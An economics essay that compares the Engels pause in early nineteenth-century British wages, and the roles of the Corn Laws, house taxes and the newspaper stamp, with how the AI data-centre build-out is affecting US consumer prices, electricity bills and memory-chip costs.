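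The dispute over food is mostly about bread. Until 1815 a regulation called the assize fixed the price of a loaf in London. Clark thinks bakers responded by changing the quality of the bread, so he calculates its price from the cost of wheat, labour, fuel, salt and candles. When the assize ended, actual bread prices quickly rose by nearly 10 percent relative to those costs. Clark attributes this to better bread. If customers were paying more for the same loaf, his index understates the rise in the cost of living, but only by about 2 percent, since bread makes up 15 to 22 percent of the cost of living.

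Neither rent nor bread comes close to explaining the whole difference, so the rest must come from many smaller choices, such as whose budget to use. Clark's index covers all wage earners, including people with servants, and gives some weight to gas lighting, which by the 1850s cost about a sixth as much as candles. Few workers had gas at home, but Clark argues that they benefited from it in streets and pubs.

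In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he judged the best parts of both indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. In *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869* (2023), Horrell rebuilt the index from the budgets of labouring families at eight dates, so that the basket changes as people start to buy tea, sugar and printed cotton. The competing indices agree well for five centuries and diverge significantly only from the later eighteenth century, when manufactured and imported goods let people switch away from whatever had become expensive. A fixed basket overstates inflation in this later period, which is a reason to think the most pessimistic figures are a little too low.

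The estimates also disagree about timing, which affects what could explain the delay. In Clark's estimates, real earnings rose only 5 percent between the 1770s and the 1800s, then 35 percent between the 1810s and the 1840s. Nearly all of the later gain came from falling prices, because money wages hardly changed. The decades of slow growth in these figures coincide with the wars against France, but in Feinstein's figures wages kept lagging for another generation after the wars, which requires another explanation.

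### Engels' pause

Allen named the lag of wages behind output after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. In the figures Allen prefers, the real wage did not grow between 1800 and 1830, while output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year. From 1860 to 1900 the real wage grew by 1.61 percent a year, faster than output per worker.

Allen's explanation depends on workers and capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) being hard to substitute for each other. Each new factory job needed a machine, as well as a house, a street and a water supply in a growing town, and extra workers could not replace these. When technology improved after 1800, the economy needed much more capital to benefit from it. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned more. The rate of profit rose from around 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the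 middle of the nineteenth, and profits rose from about 20 percent of national income to more than 40 percent.

The high profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their income, landlords about 14 percent and workers, on average, nothing, so moving income to capitalists raised total saving. Investment grew from 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

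Allen turned this account into a mathematical model, which reproduces both the stagnation of wages and the date when it ended. He had fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860 but not in between, so the correct timing is evidence in its favour. Because the model contains no tariffs or excises, its fit shows that wages could have stagnated without the Corn Laws, but it doesn't measure how much the laws contributed. The result therefore doesn't justify Allen's suggestion that "perhaps incidental features like the Corn Laws really were just incidental".

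Allen finds that rent played no major part in rising inequality, but he measures only farmland rent. He counts income from houses, including the value of their sites, as profit. If landlords in Manchester took part of the gain from industry, as Henry George would have expected, it would appear in Allen's accounts as a return to capital.

Using newer data, Crafts (2022) finds in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages still bought less than output growth would suggest, because workers did not buy the things that were getting cheaper.

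Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sell for 12 pence a yard, and earns 60 pence, half the cloth's value. A new machine doubles output to 20 yards, and competition halves the price to 6 pence. The worker's 60 pence is still half the value of the output, and it now buys twice as much cloth. But if bread and rent cost the same as before and take nearly all the worker's pay, the family lives hardly any better.

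Both explanations can be partly right, and Allen's figures show roughly how much each contributed. His growth rates imply that output per worker rose about 35 percent between 1800 and 1840, while the real wage rose by between 4 and 9 percent. Measured in the prices of the time, labour's share of income fell from 50 to 45 percent, which alone would have held wage growth to about 21 percent. The rest of the shortfall arose because the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to everything the country produced. So about half of the shortfall came from higher profits and about half from relative prices, which tariffs, excises and rents could have affected.

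### The Corn Laws

"Corn" in Britain meant grain, above all wheat. During the wars against France, blockades and bad harvests pushed wheat to record prices, averaging over 126 shillings a quarter in 1812. When peace made cheap imports likely to return, Parliament, which landowners dominated, passed the law of 1815 to keep foreign wheat off the market until the British price reached 80 shillings. Irwin and Chepeliev, economists who have studied the laws' repeal, note that the act caused an outcry because people saw it as legislation for the landowning class.

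In 1828 a sliding scale replaced the ban. The duty was 34 shillings 8 pence when wheat sold for 52 shillings, and it shrank as the price rose, reaching 1 shilling at 73. Importers therefore had a reason to hold grain in warehouses until the price rose and the duty fell, and then to sell all at once. The duty averaged about 28 percent, according to *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*.

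Supporters of the Corn Laws argued that a country that had just survived a blockade should grow its own food, and that farmers who had invested at wartime prices would otherwise be ruined. Robert Peel, the prime minister, disagreed by 1846. With the Irish potato crop failing, he repealed the laws, which split his party. The duty fell in stages to a nominal shilling in 1849.

Bread did not become much cheaper. Wheat dropped from 51 shillings in 1845 to below 40 in 1851, but was back above 70 by 1854, when Britain was at war with Russia. On Clark's figures, a pound of bread cost 2.06 pence in the 1840s and 1.98 pence in the 1850s, a fall of 4 percent. This comparison probably understates the effect of repeal, because the war and a growing population would have pushed the price up if the duty had stayed.

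If the duty raised the price of wheat by the full 28 percent, which is the upper limit, removing it would cut that price by 22 percent. Wheat made up about four fifths of the cost of a loaf, so bread would become 18 percent cheaper. Bread's weight in Clark's index is 15 percent, so the cost of living would fall by about 3 percent. A poor family that spent 30 percent of its money on bread would save nearly 6 percent.

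The actual gain was smaller because Britain traded enough to change world prices. Buying more grain abroad raised the price of grain, and selling more exports to pay for it lowered the price of those exports. Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, include these effects in a model of the British economy in 1841. They find that repeal left the country as a whole about as well off as before. Landowners lost 3 to 5 percent of their income, while workers and owners of capital gained slightly. After allowing for how much each group spent on food, the richest tenth of earners lost and the rest gained.

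That estimate covers the economy of the 1840s, and the largest benefit of repeal may have come a generation later. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and in 1894 wheat averaged under 23 shillings in Britain. The old duty, which rose as the price of wheat fell, would have kept most of this saving from British families. Just before repeal, the duty was 20 shillings when wheat was below 51 shillings, enough to nearly double the price of a 23-shilling import. Some of the costliest rules may do little harm when legislators pass them but later block a saving nobody expected.

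### Rents and the taxes on houses

Manchester grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to about 300,000 in 1851. There is little evidence on what its workers paid in rent. One widely used estimate of living standards from the 1980s took its rents from a few dozen cottages in one Staffordshire village. Clark's series is much better, with over 5,000 observations since the Middle Ages, but most come from property that charities owned, which may not resemble cellars in mill towns.

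Historians are fairly confident that rents rose faster than prices in general, but much less sure why. One cause was competition for sites within walking distance of the mills, since few workers could afford to travel before cheap trains and trams. More expensive building materials and high interest rates during the wars were also causes. Allen stresses that towns were short of capital, so builders put up houses as cheaply as they could.

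A rent index for houses of constant quality also leaves out changes in the surroundings. A worker who moved from a village to Manchester might pay more for a similar room and also have to live with foul water and smoke. A baby born in Manchester around 1841 could expect to live about 26 years, compared with about 40 nationally. Higher urban wages partly compensated for these conditions, so some of the measured rise in real wages was payment for living somewhere worse.

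The window tax, one of several taxes on houses, dated from 1696 and charged owners or occupiers by the number of windows. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab studied records from the mid-eighteenth century, when the rate jumped at 10, 15 and 20 windows, and found unusually many houses with 9, 14 or 19. People who bricked up a window lost light and air, and the government gained no revenue in return. From 1825 houses with fewer than eight windows were exempt, which spared most workers' cottages. But assessors counted a large tenement as one house, so its landlord had a reason to block windows that poor tenants needed. Parliament abolished the tax in 1851.

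Britain taxed bricks from 1784 to 1850, and by the end the duty was 5 shillings 10 pence per thousand. The duty on a small house with 12,000 bricks would have been £3.50. If the house cost £70 to build, the duty added 5 percent. With rent at 11 percent of the budget, that raises the cost of living by about half of one percent, even if tenants eventually paid all of it. The duty on glass, which lasted until 1845, was far heavier relative to its cost, but a cottage needed little glass. These taxes made houses significantly less healthy and worse designed, but they explain very little of the general rise in rents.

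### Newspapers: a tax on top of a new machine

In November 1814 *The Times* of London became the first newspaper printed on a steam press, which printed about 1,100 sheets an hour, compared with about 250 on a hand press. By the 1850s its presses printed around ten thousand an hour. Every copy also needed an official stamp, and in 1815 the government raised the duty on it to 4 pence, or 3.2 pence after a discount to publishers.

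| Year | Stamp duty after discount | Price of *The Times* | Price without the stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 3.2 pence | 7 pence | 3.8 pence |
| 1836 | 1 penny | 5 pence | 4 pence |
| 1855 | None | 4 pence | 4 pence |
| 1861 | None | 3 pence | 3 pence |

When Parliament cut the duty to a penny in 1836, the publisher saved 2.2 pence a copy and lowered the price by 2 pence. When Parliament abolished the compulsory stamp in 1855, the price fell by the full penny. Readers therefore got nearly all of both tax cuts. But the price without the stamp stayed at about 4 pence for forty years, so the saving from the steam press did not lower it. Some of that saving went into a larger paper with faster news, and some into profit.

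The duty probably helped the publisher keep that profit, because it made a legal penny newspaper impossible and so protected established papers from cheap rivals. Radical publishers sold unstamped papers anyway. The *Poor Man's Guardian* cost a penny from 1831, and hundreds of people went to prison for selling such papers. The government openly wanted to keep political argument away from the poor, though the stamp also paid for free delivery by post. The 1836 act combined the lower duty with tougher enforcement. Unstamped papers had to buy stamps or close, so some of the poorest readers paid more after the tax cut.

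Prices changed much more after 1855. The *Daily Telegraph* started that June at 2 pence and within three months cost a penny, when *The Times* cost four. The end of the one-penny stamp tax can directly explain only one penny of that difference. Fast presses, cheaper machine-made paper and the prospect of selling advertisements to a mass readership explain much of the rest. Parliament had also abolished the duty on advertisements in 1853. But these changes could not produce a penny paper while the stamp alone cost a penny, so the tax had been blocking savings much larger than the tax itself.

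The duty on paper lasted until 1861, by then at 1½ pence a pound. Even on a newspaper weighing a quarter of a pound, it came to less than half a penny. When the duty ended, *The Times* cut its price by a penny, more than it saved in tax, presumably because penny papers were taking its readers.

### War, harvests and population

The wars of 1793 to 1815 affected living standards in more ways than the tariff that followed them. On Clark's index, the cost of living rose 75 percent between the 1780s and the 1810s. Bad harvests explain some of the worst years, such as 1800, and war made it harder to import grain when crops failed.

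Wartime government borrowing also absorbed savings that could have gone into mills and houses. Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth found that one London bank rationed its loans because a legal ceiling on interest rates left it little room to charge more. Government borrowing may therefore have left private borrowers without credit. If Allen is right that wages could not rise until enough capital had accumulated, this could have delayed the rise considerably, although his model does not include this effect.

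After 1815, interest on war debt made up more than half of government spending. Parliament abolished the income tax in 1816 and relied mainly on duties on goods such as beer, tea, sugar and soap until Peel brought the income tax back in 1842. Poor households paid these duties when they bought these goods, and much of the money went to wealthy people who held government bonds.

Customs and excise brought in about 8 percent of national income around 1840, a heavy burden but roughly the same as in the 1780s. These duties therefore help explain why British workers were poor, but they explain much less of why sixty years of progress raised their real wages so little.

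Population growth is a more likely cause of the pause in wage growth. Great Britain's population doubled between 1801 and 1851, and each new worker needed equipment and somewhere to live. When Allen removed this growth from his model, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause disappeared. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth held wages down only while capital was scarce.

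### How much policy can explain

Real wages in 1840 would have had to be 24 to 30 percent higher to close the gap that had opened since 1800. On the generous assumption that the whole duty reached the price of bread, removing the Corn Laws would have raised real wages by 3 percent, and by nearly 6 percent for the poorest families. Removing the duty on bricks would have added half a percent at most. Together, these policies account for about a tenth to a fifth of the shortfall. The true share is probably lower, because Irwin and Chepeliev find that workers gained little from repeal. Including war finance could raise it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that effect. If Clark's wage estimates are right, the gap was much smaller than 24 to 30 percent.

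Some historians see a similar pattern in the recent American economy. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares early nineteenth-century Britain with recent decades in the United States, when technology advanced while typical wages stagnated and profits soared. The comparison is broadly fair, but household budgets have changed so much that the same policies would have different effects. Food accounts for about 13 percent of an average American household's spending today, compared with around half for English earners in the 1820s, so a grain tariff would do far less harm. Housing accounts for about a third, compared with 11 percent in Clark's index, so limits on building matter much more than they did.

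Britain was also unusual in selling so much of its cheap output abroad. A country that uses most of what it automates would keep more of the saving, and a country that only buys the automated goods could gain without first paying for the machines. Allen's account applies best to a technology that needs a lot of new equipment and construction before it pays off. If an invention runs on machines that people already own, wages could rise without decades of investment first.

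## Consumer prices during the AI build-out

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest investors in AI data centres, spent about $200 billion on capital projects in 2024. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) cites a projection that this spending will approach $1 trillion by 2027. By late 2026 it had pushed up the prices of memory chips and wholesale electricity, and there was little sign yet that AI was making goods and services cheaper.

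AI lowers production costs when a firm needs fewer hours of work for each unit it sells. Building data centres raises other people's costs, because it uses power, chips, electricians and land that they also want. Rising share prices also add to demand. If shareholders spend 3 cents a year out of each extra dollar of wealth, a $1 trillion gain adds $30 billion a year to spending, or about 0.1 percent of the American economy. People who own no shares pay the higher prices without receiving any of the gain.

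The savings from AI take longer to arrive than the costs. In spring 2026, David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, thought most companies had probably not saved much with the newest models and were even less likely to have passed any savings on to consumers, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*.

### Estimates of the effect on inflation

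The Minneapolis Fed concluded in August 2026 that AI was moderately heating up the economy, and that lower inflation from AI was "possible, not yet evident". It based this judgment on national statistics and interviews with two of its economists, not on a statistical estimate. Private investment had stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018 because a fall in housing investment offset the spending on data centres. High interest rates explain part of that fall, but building data centres also raises construction costs and may draw money away from housing. If so, households will bear some of the cost years later through higher rents.

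Business investment is the largest inflation risk from AI, according to *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026), from the Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina. The paper describes how this spending could raise consumer prices, for example by making the chips in cars more expensive, but does not measure the effect. It puts spending on chips, servers and fibre at $800 billion a year and data-centre construction at only about $50 billion, in a $32 trillion economy, which suggests that any effect would come more from equipment than from construction.

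Construction wages rose 4.3 percent in the year to March 2026, compared with 3.5 percent for all workers. Kelly attributes this to data centres, but deportations were shrinking the construction workforce at the same time. Land prices near data centres may have risen too, though there is no good national estimate.

Expectations can raise prices before anyone has built anything. In the model behind the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, households and firms expect a productivity boom and spend the expected gains early, so inflation rises before productivity does. Inflation rises further if the central bank keeps interest rates low. Higher rates would restrain prices but make borrowing more expensive. An extra half a percentage point on a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage adds about $100 to the monthly payment, and American consumer price indices don't include that increase.

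*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) combines AI patents, investment, AI-related capital and data-centre activity into a quarterly index, then measures how American inflation moved with that index after allowing for other influences. It estimates that AI added an average of nearly 0.2 percentage points to annual inflation between 2007 and 2025, leaving prices about 4 percent higher at the end of the period than they would have been without it.

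AI's estimated contribution to inflation depends heavily on the index used. An index based only on the services of AI-related capital gives a contribution of close to 1 percentage point a year, while one based only on patents gives a contribution indistinguishable from zero. One point a year would be about two fifths of all American inflation since 2007, which is hard to believe because most firms had barely used the technology before 2022. The index also rose fastest in the years when the pandemic, war and tariffs were raising prices.

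Abo-Zaid's comparison of industries is more informative. After late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries where many jobs involve analysis and information processing. But having many such jobs indicates what AI could do in an industry, not what firms actually use it for. Other things can also raise prices in these industries. Fund managers, for example, charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so their fees rise with the stock market whether or not they use AI.

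By contrast, a European study by Borowski and colleagues, which Abo-Zaid cites, found that producer prices rose more slowly in industries that had adopted more AI. Adoption is a more direct measure of the AI use that should lower costs, although firms under pressure to keep prices down may also adopt AI sooner. Both results can be true if AI has made the firms that use it more efficient while the equipment it needs has become more expensive for everyone.

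Abo-Zaid also forecasts that AI could raise the inflation rate by 1 percentage point or more over ten years. A rise of that size would last only if the Federal Reserve tolerated it.

*Deutsche Bank asked AI if it's true...* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the bank's economists asked three AI systems to estimate how AI would affect inflation within a year. In all three answers, the most likely outcome was little effect. The answers put the chance that AI would raise inflation at 20 to 40 percent and the chance that it would meaningfully lower inflation at 5 percent. The economists suggested that these answers might only reflect the hedging in the economists' writing used to train the systems.

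In spring 2026, American prices were rising faster than wages, according to Fortune (2026). AI was probably a minor cause. The war in Iran had raised oil prices, and tariffs had made goods more expensive.

### From a data centre to a household's bill

Electricity is the household expense most directly exposed to AI, and regulators largely decide who pays for it. Data centres used about 4.5 percent of American electricity in 2024. Projections for 2030 range from 9 to 17 percent, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?*.

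One route to household bills runs through capacity markets, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The largest belongs to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, as well as in Washington, DC. It works roughly like this:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, including data centres that companies plan to build, and adds a safety margin.
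2. Power plants offer to be available at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough.
3. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for every plant. More expected demand means accepting more expensive offers.
4. PJM charges electricity suppliers according to their customers' share of peak demand, and the suppliers recover the money through household rates.

For the year starting in June 2025, the price of capacity rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak accounts for $32 of capacity costs a year at the old price and $296 at the new one, an increase of $22 a month. Customers of utilities that own power plants pay less of this increase, because those utilities also receive the higher payments. The next two auctions ended at about $330, the most a temporary cap allowed.

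E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consulting firm's study, attributes part of the jump to growing demand, mainly from data centres. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and planned data centres added $9.3 billion to an auction that cost $14.7 billion in total. Plant closures and stricter rules for counting how much a plant can reliably supply also contributed.

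Existing power plants now earn far more without producing more electricity, much as the best farmland in Ricardo's theory of rent earned more once farmers needed worse land. High prices should attract new plants, but PJM stopped reviewing new applications to connect in 2022 while it worked through a backlog. These slow procedures therefore helped rising demand push up prices.

The other main route is the shared cost of the grid. Poles, wires and substations cost about the same however much power flows through them, so

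price per kilowatt-hour = (shared grid costs ÷ kilowatt-hours sold) + cost of the power itself

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, has shared costs of $600 million and pays 6 cents for each kilowatt-hour of power. A data centre would then add another 2 billion kilowatt-hours of yearly demand. The last column is the yearly bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

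| Case | Shared costs | Price per kilowatt-hour | Household's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $600 million | 12 cents | $1,200 |
| Data centre uses spare grid capacity | $600 million | 11 cents | $1,100 |
| Grid needs $240 million a year of upgrades, and everyone shares the cost | $840 million | 13 cents | $1,300 |
| Data centre pays for the upgrades | $600 million | 11 cents | $1,100 |
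| Everyone shares the upgrades, then the data centre closes | $840 million | 14.4 cents | $1,440 |

The household breaks even if the upgrades cost $120 million a year, which is what the data centre would pay towards shared costs at the old rate of 6 cents. The last case is the worst, because the remaining customers have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

### Whether bills have gone up

Up to 2024, data centres seem to have lowered American electricity bills slightly on average. *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that doubling data-centre capacity cut residential prices by about 4 percent. Developers tend to build data centres where power is cheap, which would make their effect on prices look better than it is in a simple comparison, so the researchers corrected for this. Utilities, which profit when demand grows, fund much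 of the work at EPRI, the institute behind the study.

Earlier research found a similar pattern without that correction. Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025) quotes press coverage reporting that demand for electricity in North Dakota rose almost 40 percent between 2019 and 2024, partly because of data centres, while inflation-adjusted prices fell by around 3 cents. Nationally, the biggest causes of rising rates were the cost of poles and wires and the cost of protecting them from disasters.

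Other studies find increases. E3 describes a Georgia Tech working paper in which retail rates rose slightly in some counties after their first data centre opened. Utilities spread costs over areas much wider than a county, so comparing counties can miss part of the effect. A data centre can also add to local congestion costs, which arise when the lines into an area are full and more expensive plants nearby have to run. If the data centre added $2 per megawatt-hour and households paid all of it, the household in the example would pay another $20 a year.

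*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) gives the largest estimate, which is for wholesale prices, by simulating American power plants hour by hour with and without data centres. It estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally and 15 percent in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. It predicts that the national effect will reach 12.3 percent by 2028. In the example, a 6.9 percent rise in the cost of power would add about $41 to the household's bill, cancelling two fifths of the $100 saving from spreading grid costs over more sales.

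Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing. The study that found lower bills ends in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity price took effect. Data centres could use spare capacity in those years, but parts of the grid have since run short of it. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a literature review funded by Google's charitable arm, reports that electricity prices kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster than inflation in 2025. *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (Rutgers Policy Lab, 2026) answers "Mostly Not. Yet." That seems right for the country as a whole, but it is too reassuring for households in PJM's area.

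Higher electricity rates still have only a small effect on the cost of living. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 17 cents each pays $1,700, or about 2 percent of average household spending, so a 10 percent rise in rates would add about 0.2 percent to its spending. Businesses will also pass on some of their higher electricity costs to consumers. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) forecasts that data centres will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to consumer price inflation in 2030.

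### Making data centres pay

Regulators can set separate terms for large users, called large-load tariffs. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from the worst case in the table. Requests for power from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had been requesting power they might never use. Virginia's regulator has approved similar terms that start in 2027, with 14-year contracts for users of at least 25 megawatts.

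This protection matters more if demand for AI disappoints, because a utility that builds for a customer who never arrives will usually ask its other customers to pay. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, warns that a $7 trillion build-out with no guarantee of demand threatens the savings households have had so far.

A large-load tariff can make a company pay for the new substation it needs, but it cannot stop data centres from raising the wholesale price of power. Households buy from the same regional market, so they pay the higher price too. It would help if AI companies built their own power plants, but most states give the local utility a monopoly that can prevent this.

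In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to shield households from the cost of their data centres. The pledge "needs enforcement", according to a Brookings analysis quoted on the technology site Live in the Future. Anthropic separately promised to cover price increases caused by its data centres but did not share details of its deals with electricity companies, as Rogelberg reported. Paying for a substation is straightforward, but thousands of buyers and sellers set the capacity price together, so someone would have to calculate each company's share, and the companies would have reason to dispute the answer.

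Public opposition to data centres has grown. The share of people who blamed them for higher electricity prices rose from 28 percent in summer 2025 to 53 percent by early summer 2026, according to Heatmap Pro polls cited in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the think tank NCEA. State legislatures have considered bans on construction, and some local governments have passed moratoriums. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls data centres a scapegoat in *New Study Confirms What We've Been Saying*, which relies on the EPRI study.

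A town that keeps a data centre out avoids its noise, water use and share of local grid upgrades. But if the company builds elsewhere in the same regional market, the town's residents still pay the higher wholesale electricity price and get none of the property tax. Local bans do little to lower bills unless enough places adopt them to reduce total construction.

### Memory chips

Memory chips became scarce without any tax, licence or building limit. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and new chip factories take years to build, so for now supply can hardly respond to higher prices. The Week's *Is AI's juice worth the financial squeeze?* reports announced price increases from $1,699 to $1,999 for the MacBook Pro and from $399 to $499 for the cheapest Xbox. Goldman Sachs forecast an increase of roughly 10 percent in 2026 for a far larger group of products, computers and non-Apple smartphones.

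Someone who replaces a MacBook Pro every four years pays $75 more a year. Analysts expect the chip shortage to last through 2027, according to the newsletter Platformer. High prices encourage chip makers to expand, so this increase is more likely to reverse than one caused by limits on home building.

### Costs first, savings later

The journalist Derek Thompson argued on 2 October 2026 that Americans dislike AI partly because its builders promised to make nearly everything cheap, but prices have so far risen. *AI was sold as a deflation machine* (Neely, 2026) recounts his essay, which says the public also heard that AI might take their jobs. Most people still have their jobs, while the build-out creates new billionaires. Thompson also pointed out that the Conference Board's measure of consumer confidence had fallen to its lowest level since 2014.

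Thompson is right about the order of events. Consumer confidence is weaker evidence, because oil prices and tariffs give people other reasons to be pessimistic. Most of the price increases that economists can trace to AI are modest, so they explain the anger only if people are reacting to a few visible prices, such as electricity, or to the broken promise itself.

Two days earlier, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) had made a related complaint in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, arguing that the boom had brought ordinary people higher interest rates and hardly any jobs. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that construction employment had grown since late 2022, especially in the trades that data centres need, and that construction workers' real wages had risen. Higher pay for electricians is a benefit of the boom, but it also adds to the cost of building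 a house.

Defenders of AI can also answer that new technologies usually take years to lower prices. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, compares the present with the 1990s, when Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan believed, before the statistics showed it, that computers were raising productivity. According to Fine Day Radio, she thinks AI's gains may be similarly hard to see, or may not have arrived yet. In Britain, cotton cloth became cheap decades after yarn did. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale told Axios that the Industrial Revolution eventually led to the falling prices of the 1870s.

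The comparison makes the delay unsurprising, but it is not evidence that the savings will come or that buyers will get them. In a World Economic Forum survey that Axios reported in June 2026, economists expected notable productivity gains to take another two years in most industries, longer than they had thought in January. Software should be an early test of whether prices fall, since AI already does much of the programming. Platformer reported in mid-2026 that prices for computer software and accessories had instead risen 15 percent, though that category also includes hardware, some of which contains the same scarce memory chips.
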